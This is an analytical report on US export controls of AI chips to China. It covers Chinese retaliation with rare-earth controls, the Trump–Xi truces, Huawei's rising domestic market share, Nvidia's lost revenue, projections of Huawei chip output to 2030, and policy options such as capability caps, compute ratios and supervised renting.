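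Older, simpler chips could also become scarce. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) warns that China is about to increase production of these chips so much that it could drive foreign makers out of business. China could then restrict their sale, as it already has with rare earths. Nearly all electronic equipment needs these chips, including the servers and power systems in AI data centres.

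### How China has retaliated so far

China's rare-earth controls have been its most effective response. Soon after Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods. China replied with tariffs and restrictions on rare earths, and at one stage tariffs were heading towards 150%, according to Outlook India's *US-China Trade Truce Extended* (2026).

In September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China announced broad new controls on rare earths the next month. Both governments shelved these measures in a truce that Trump and Xi agreed to in South Korea on 30 October, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China had shown that it could make Washington suspend an export control, but the main restrictions on AI chips stayed in place.

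The two leaders extended the truce in September 2026, but only to 10 January 2027. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the extra two months a "compliance period" to test whether China would buy the farm products it had promised, according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump-Xi meeting just kicked can down the road* (2026). Each country also agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of the other's goods in non-sensitive sectors. The leaders made no progress on rare earths or Taiwan. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said his side had taken export controls that concern national security "off the table", according to The Korea Times.

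China also proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies in October 2026, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology that is already public and does not cover foreigners who use Chinese AI through websites or apps, so it would do little immediate harm to the United States. But it would give Beijing another way to pressure foreign companies that rely on Chinese technology.

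When Washington restricted remote access to AI chips in November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China's suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire late that month, according to NDTV, so it could easily retaliate by letting the ban resume. But Xi said that disagreements should not escalate, and Trump put off tougher chip limits before the two met in Shenzhen. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, thinks Beijing sees its relationship with Trump as the best way to prevent further controls.

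The MATCH Act, a proposed American law, could change this by pressing allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to match US limits on selling chipmaking machines to China. The Senate has added it to its version of the annual defence bill. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, told CNA that such limits were likely to be "a pretty big red line" for China. Paul Triolo, a technology policy adviser, expects Beijing to respond with wider controls on rare earths and the equipment for processing them.

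Trump may also have less room to compromise. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and have signalled they will push for stricter chip controls. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, expects more tit-for-tat measures after the new Congress meets in January, the same month the truce expires. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

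## Does withholding chips help the United States in the long run?

If very powerful AI arrives by about 2028, withholding chips helps the United States, because Chinese factories cannot replace the missing chips by then. If it arrives in the 2030s, China's chip industry will have had time to grow, and the controls may have helped it grow. So far the controls have brought Huawei more customers and more users for its software. But Huawei cannot make enough chips for the customers it has, and Beijing has been protecting Huawei's home market even when Washington allows chip sales to China.

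### The case that controls defeat themselves

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the best-known critic of the controls. He told Congress in December 2026 that banning all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, though he accepted some limits for national security (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser in 2025, made a similar case. Some policy researchers also have doubts. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) cites work by James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who found that poorly designed export controls have often hurt the country that imposed them.

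The strongest version of the argument against withholding chips is that it gives Huawei customers. A developer that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to spend months adapting its software to Huawei's, but it has to adapt if the United States bars the Nvidia chips. Huawei then earns money to design its next chip, and its suppliers can build factories knowing that someone will buy the output.

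Huawei's software also improves as developers use it. Epoch AI describes a possible "flywheel" in which Chinese developers help fix CANN, Huawei's programming system, and give Huawei an early look at how new models work. Better chips and software then help the developers build better models, which expose more faults. Many Chinese developers publish their designs anyway, so they may share more with Huawei than American developers do with Nvidia.

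Withholding chips costs Nvidia revenue that it could spend on research, and Huawei may eventually sell its systems to other countries. The United States also loses leverage over China, since it can only threaten to cut off a country that depends on its chips. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial services company Gavekal, compared selling chips to a drug dealer's strategy of getting customers hooked to gain power over them.

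### Would China have done it anyway?

China wanted its own chips long before the 2022 controls. In 2014 the government set up a national fund to invest in chipmaking, and in 2018 Huawei released CANN. According to McGuire, TSMC made Huawei's first Ascend 910 chips until the first Trump administration stopped it in 2020. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the United States could not get China "addicted" to American chips, because China would develop its own industry regardless. In his view, selling chips would only help China during the many years it would take to build that industry.

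The controls probably made China more determined. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that China could not accept other countries deciding whether to sell it chips, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. But lifting the controls now would not remove China's fear of being cut off, because a later American government could bring them back.

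Beijing's response to the H200 is the best evidence on this question. In December 2025, McGuire thought China's refusal of weaker Nvidia chips was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. Washington then offered the much better H200, and Beijing kept most of those out too. That counts against McGuire's view, but it is a bigger problem for Huang's strategy, because Chinese companies cannot become dependent on chips that their government won't let them buy.

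### Who sells AI chips in China?

Chinese chipmakers have gained a large share of their home market. The table combines figures from two market research companies, IDC and TrendForce. The IDC figures come from Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* and Baptista and Pan's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. The TrendForce figures come from The Korea Times.

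| Measure | Foreign suppliers | Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| IDC, chips shipped in 2025 | Nvidia 55%, AMD 4% | 41% |
| IDC, chips shipped in the first half of 2026 | Nvidia 34% | Huawei 28%, the next four 19% |
| TrendForce, AI server market in 2025 | 34% | 66% |
| TrendForce, AI server market in 2026 (forecast) | 21% | nearly 80% |

The two companies give very different figures for 2025, perhaps because they count different products, but both show foreign suppliers losing ground. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips in 2026, 136% more than in 2025.

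IDC's shipment figures support part of Huang's argument. Nvidia's shipments to China fell 44% in the first half of 2026, to 678,000 chips, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. But IDC's growth rates imply that total shipments rose only about 5% over the year, so Chinese companies were gaining share in a market that had barely grown. The figures also count all chips equally, whatever their performance. IDC did not say which chips Nvidia sold, but licensed H200s had hardly begun to arrive by then, so most were probably weaker cards or smuggled chips.

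Market share is also weak evidence of whether Nvidia's absence increased Huawei's sales. Xu said Huawei could not make enough chips to satisfy demand even in China. Huawei's consumer business chief, Richard Yu, said the company's phones and AI chips were competing for the same "very limited" factory capacity, according to The Business Times' *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design*. While the shortage lasts, Huawei can sell every chip it makes, even if Nvidia sells more.

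Extra customers could still persuade Chinese companies to build more factories, but those factories need chipmaking machines and memory that the United States also restricts. The critics' argument is therefore stronger against controls on chips than against controls on the machines. In June 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the machine controls crucial. Selling chips while withholding machines would probably slow Huawei the most in the long run, but it would help Chinese AI developers immediately.

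### How much does Nvidia lose?

Huang valued the Chinese market at $50 billion in 2025. Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, according to IBTimes Australia's *Jensen Huang's Nvidia Exit Could Hand China's AI Chip Market to Huawei*. That is about $460 billion a year, so winning the whole Chinese market at Huang's figure would have raised Nvidia's revenue by only about 11%. The real loss is smaller, because American companies want more chips than they can get and would buy many of those that Nvidia can't sell to China.

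The loss could matter more later. Morgan Stanley estimates that the Chinese market could reach 646 billion yuan (about $96 billion) by 2030, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. If the worldwide chip shortage has ended by then, Nvidia may no longer be able to sell the same chips elsewhere.

### Huawei's software and foreign sales

The controls seem most likely to backfire in software, because developers can improve it even when chips are scarce. Huawei has released much of CANN's code and is connecting its chips to PyTorch, a tool developers worldwide use to build AI models. Brookings says Zhipu's GLM-5 relied entirely on Chinese chips but does not separate training from inference. Xu expects many Chinese developers, who still train largely on Nvidia chips, to start training models on the 950DT in 2027.

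There is less evidence that other countries are adopting Chinese systems. Huawei began selling its Ascend 950 chips and a larger computing system in South Korea in November 2026, with help from local partners including SK Shieldus, according to *Huawei начала продавать ИИ-ускорители в Южной Корее* (2026). In September, Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei's 910C for a $494 million government project, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. Malaysia's would be the first foreign government known to choose Chinese AI chips over American ones. Huawei also wants to build a data centre for Egypt's government, and the Trump administration has been working on a competing offer.

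These sales are small. If a 910C cost $20,000, Malaysia's entire budget would buy about 25,000 chips, less than 2% of the number Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Xu said Huawei had no plan to expand fully abroad because of the shortage at home, and was supplying only limited numbers to countries with especially strong demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

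McGuire argues, as Anthropic does in its second scenario, that selling American chips to China would free Huawei's chips for export. In December 2025 he found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. His argument is convincing while chips are scarce, but once Huawei can make more chips than China needs, it can export the surplus whether or not Nvidia sells to China.

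### Why the date matters

In January 2026, Tal Feldman and former national security adviser Jake Sullivan wrote that the right export policy depends on whether AI will soon reach superintelligence or stop improving much for a long time. They favoured tighter controls if superintelligence was close. Brookings, which quotes them, argued the following month that AI progress had reached a plateau, so briefly delaying China's progress would bring no decisive advantage and the controls would mainly shut American companies out of a large market.

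AI improved quickly during 2026, so the claim about a plateau has not held up. But the rest of the argument could still be right if progress slows before AI becomes powerful enough to give one country a lasting lead.

The AI Futures Project, which strongly supports the controls, also expects a date in the 2030s to favour China, partly because China's advantage in electricity supply would matter more by then. The group thinks China could make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if the controls are weakly enforced. Strict enforcement, including of controls on chipmaking machines and components, could delay that until the late 2030s.

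### What could Huawei make by 2030?

Epoch's optimistic case for 2030 assumes that Chinese factories can process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30% of them for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). That would be 600,000 HBM wafers a month, about 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents (H100e) a year, compared with 880,000 in 2026.

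Other estimates put China's DRAM capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month by the end of 2030. With that capacity and everything else in Epoch's case unchanged, Huawei would produce 8 to 13 million H100e.

Logic dies could also become a problem. At the yields estimated for the Ascend 950, making 15 million H100e a year would take about 120,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have advanced capacity for 80,000 a month in 2027. Huawei would therefore need better yields, better chips or many more factories. Epoch does not expect China to make its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

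Huawei hopes to get round this with LogicFolding, its name for the stacked logic due to reach Ascend chips in 2030. By 2031, it wants to fit as many transistors into a given area as a 1.4-nanometre process would. But both dies in a stack have to work. Epoch calculates that at present defect rates, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, compared with about 1% of stacks made from the largest AI dies. Nvidia plans to stack logic in its chips in 2028, using a much more advanced process.

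Even in the optimistic case, Nvidia's 2028 output would be about seven times Huawei's 2030 output. That is close to the current ratio of AI chips American companies own to those Chinese companies own, rent or smuggle. China could therefore roughly maintain its present position without foreign chips only if American production stopped growing after 2028.

### Toy example: powerful AI in 2027 or 2032

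Suppose the United States sells China chips worth 2 million H100e every year, starting in 2027.

If powerful AI arrives at the end of 2027, China will have received one year of chip sales. Earlier estimates suggest it would have about 7.2 million H100e without them, so the sales raise its total by 28%, to 9.2 million. Huawei's output hardly changes, because it is already selling everything it can make. If American companies have about 90 million H100e by then, their lead falls from roughly 12.5 times China's total to 10 times. This shortens China's lag by only one or two months under the earlier formula, but China can also run 28% more copies of its models.

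If powerful AI arrives at the end of 2032, China will have received 12 million H100e through the sales, but the sales may also have discouraged investment in Chinese chips. Suppose that without the sales, Huawei would have made 15 million H100e a year from 2030 to 2032, or 45 million in total. The sales would leave China with less computing power only if they reduced that output by more than 12 million, or 27%.

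| Arrival | American chips sold | Cut in Huawei's output needed to cancel them out |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 2 million H100e | More than Huawei is expected to make that year |
| End of 2032, Huawei makes 15 million a year | 12 million H100e | 27% |
| End of 2032, Huawei makes 5 million a year | 12 million H100e | 80% |

The example leaves out the wear on older chips and any chips Huawei makes in 2028 and 2029. It shows that selling chips makes most sense if powerful AI is far off and China's industry would otherwise do very well. A 27% reduction might be possible if Chinese companies were free to choose Nvidia, but it seems unlikely while Beijing limits imports and tells companies to prioritize Chinese chips.

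The United States could also start selling more chips later if powerful AI turned out to be further away, but it could not take back chips it had already sold. However, Chinese developers who had spent years building software for Huawei might not return to Nvidia. On present evidence, selling chips that cannot be taken back is the greater risk, because the chip shortage limits Chinese developers now and most of them still prefer Nvidia when they can get it.

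### Options between a ban and free trade

According to *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026), the Trump administration has considered limiting China to American chips about 18 months behind the best ones. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that American chips are improving faster than Chinese ones, so even an older American chip can be better than anything Huawei makes. For example, Nvidia's B300, released in late 2025, would become available to China around mid-2027 under this rule, and would be more than twice as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as Huawei's new Ascend 960DT.

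Phillips-Robins and Tan would instead allow only chips about as good as those China can make in large numbers. That would let Nvidia compete with Huawei without giving Chinese developers the benefit of faster American progress. The Ascend 960DT should roughly match the H200's arithmetic speed, so the H200 might qualify once Huawei was producing enough 960DTs. But Beijing may not want chips that are no better than Huawei's, since it already discouraged companies from buying the H20.

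Quality limits also do not stop China from buying huge numbers of older chips. Phillips-Robins and Tan say the cap in the January 2026 rule could still allow as many as 2 million H200s. They suggest limiting sales so that the United States keeps eight or nine times as much AI computing power as China. Representative John Moolenaar, a Republican, proposed stopping sales whenever the United States has less than ten times as much as China.

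A ratio is hard to apply because nobody knows exactly how many chips China has. If American companies own 35 million H100e, a ratio of eight allows China about 4.4 million. China could buy another 400,000 if it has 4 million, but none if it has 6 million. Moolenaar's ratio allows only 3.5 million, so it would block all sales unless officials left out the 1.2 million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad. Government estimates can also be far off. The Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Because chips last for years, a bad estimate would still have effects long after officials corrected it.

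Supervised renting would give the United States more control. The Commerce Department could use its new licences to let Chinese companies rent a limited number of chips in data centres that report who is using them. Chinese developers would keep using Nvidia's software, and American companies would still earn money from them. Unlike a sale, renting would let the United States cut off access if AI began to improve much faster. Cutting off access would be less useful if officials noticed the faster progress too late, because a developer could have copied a finished model to China by then.
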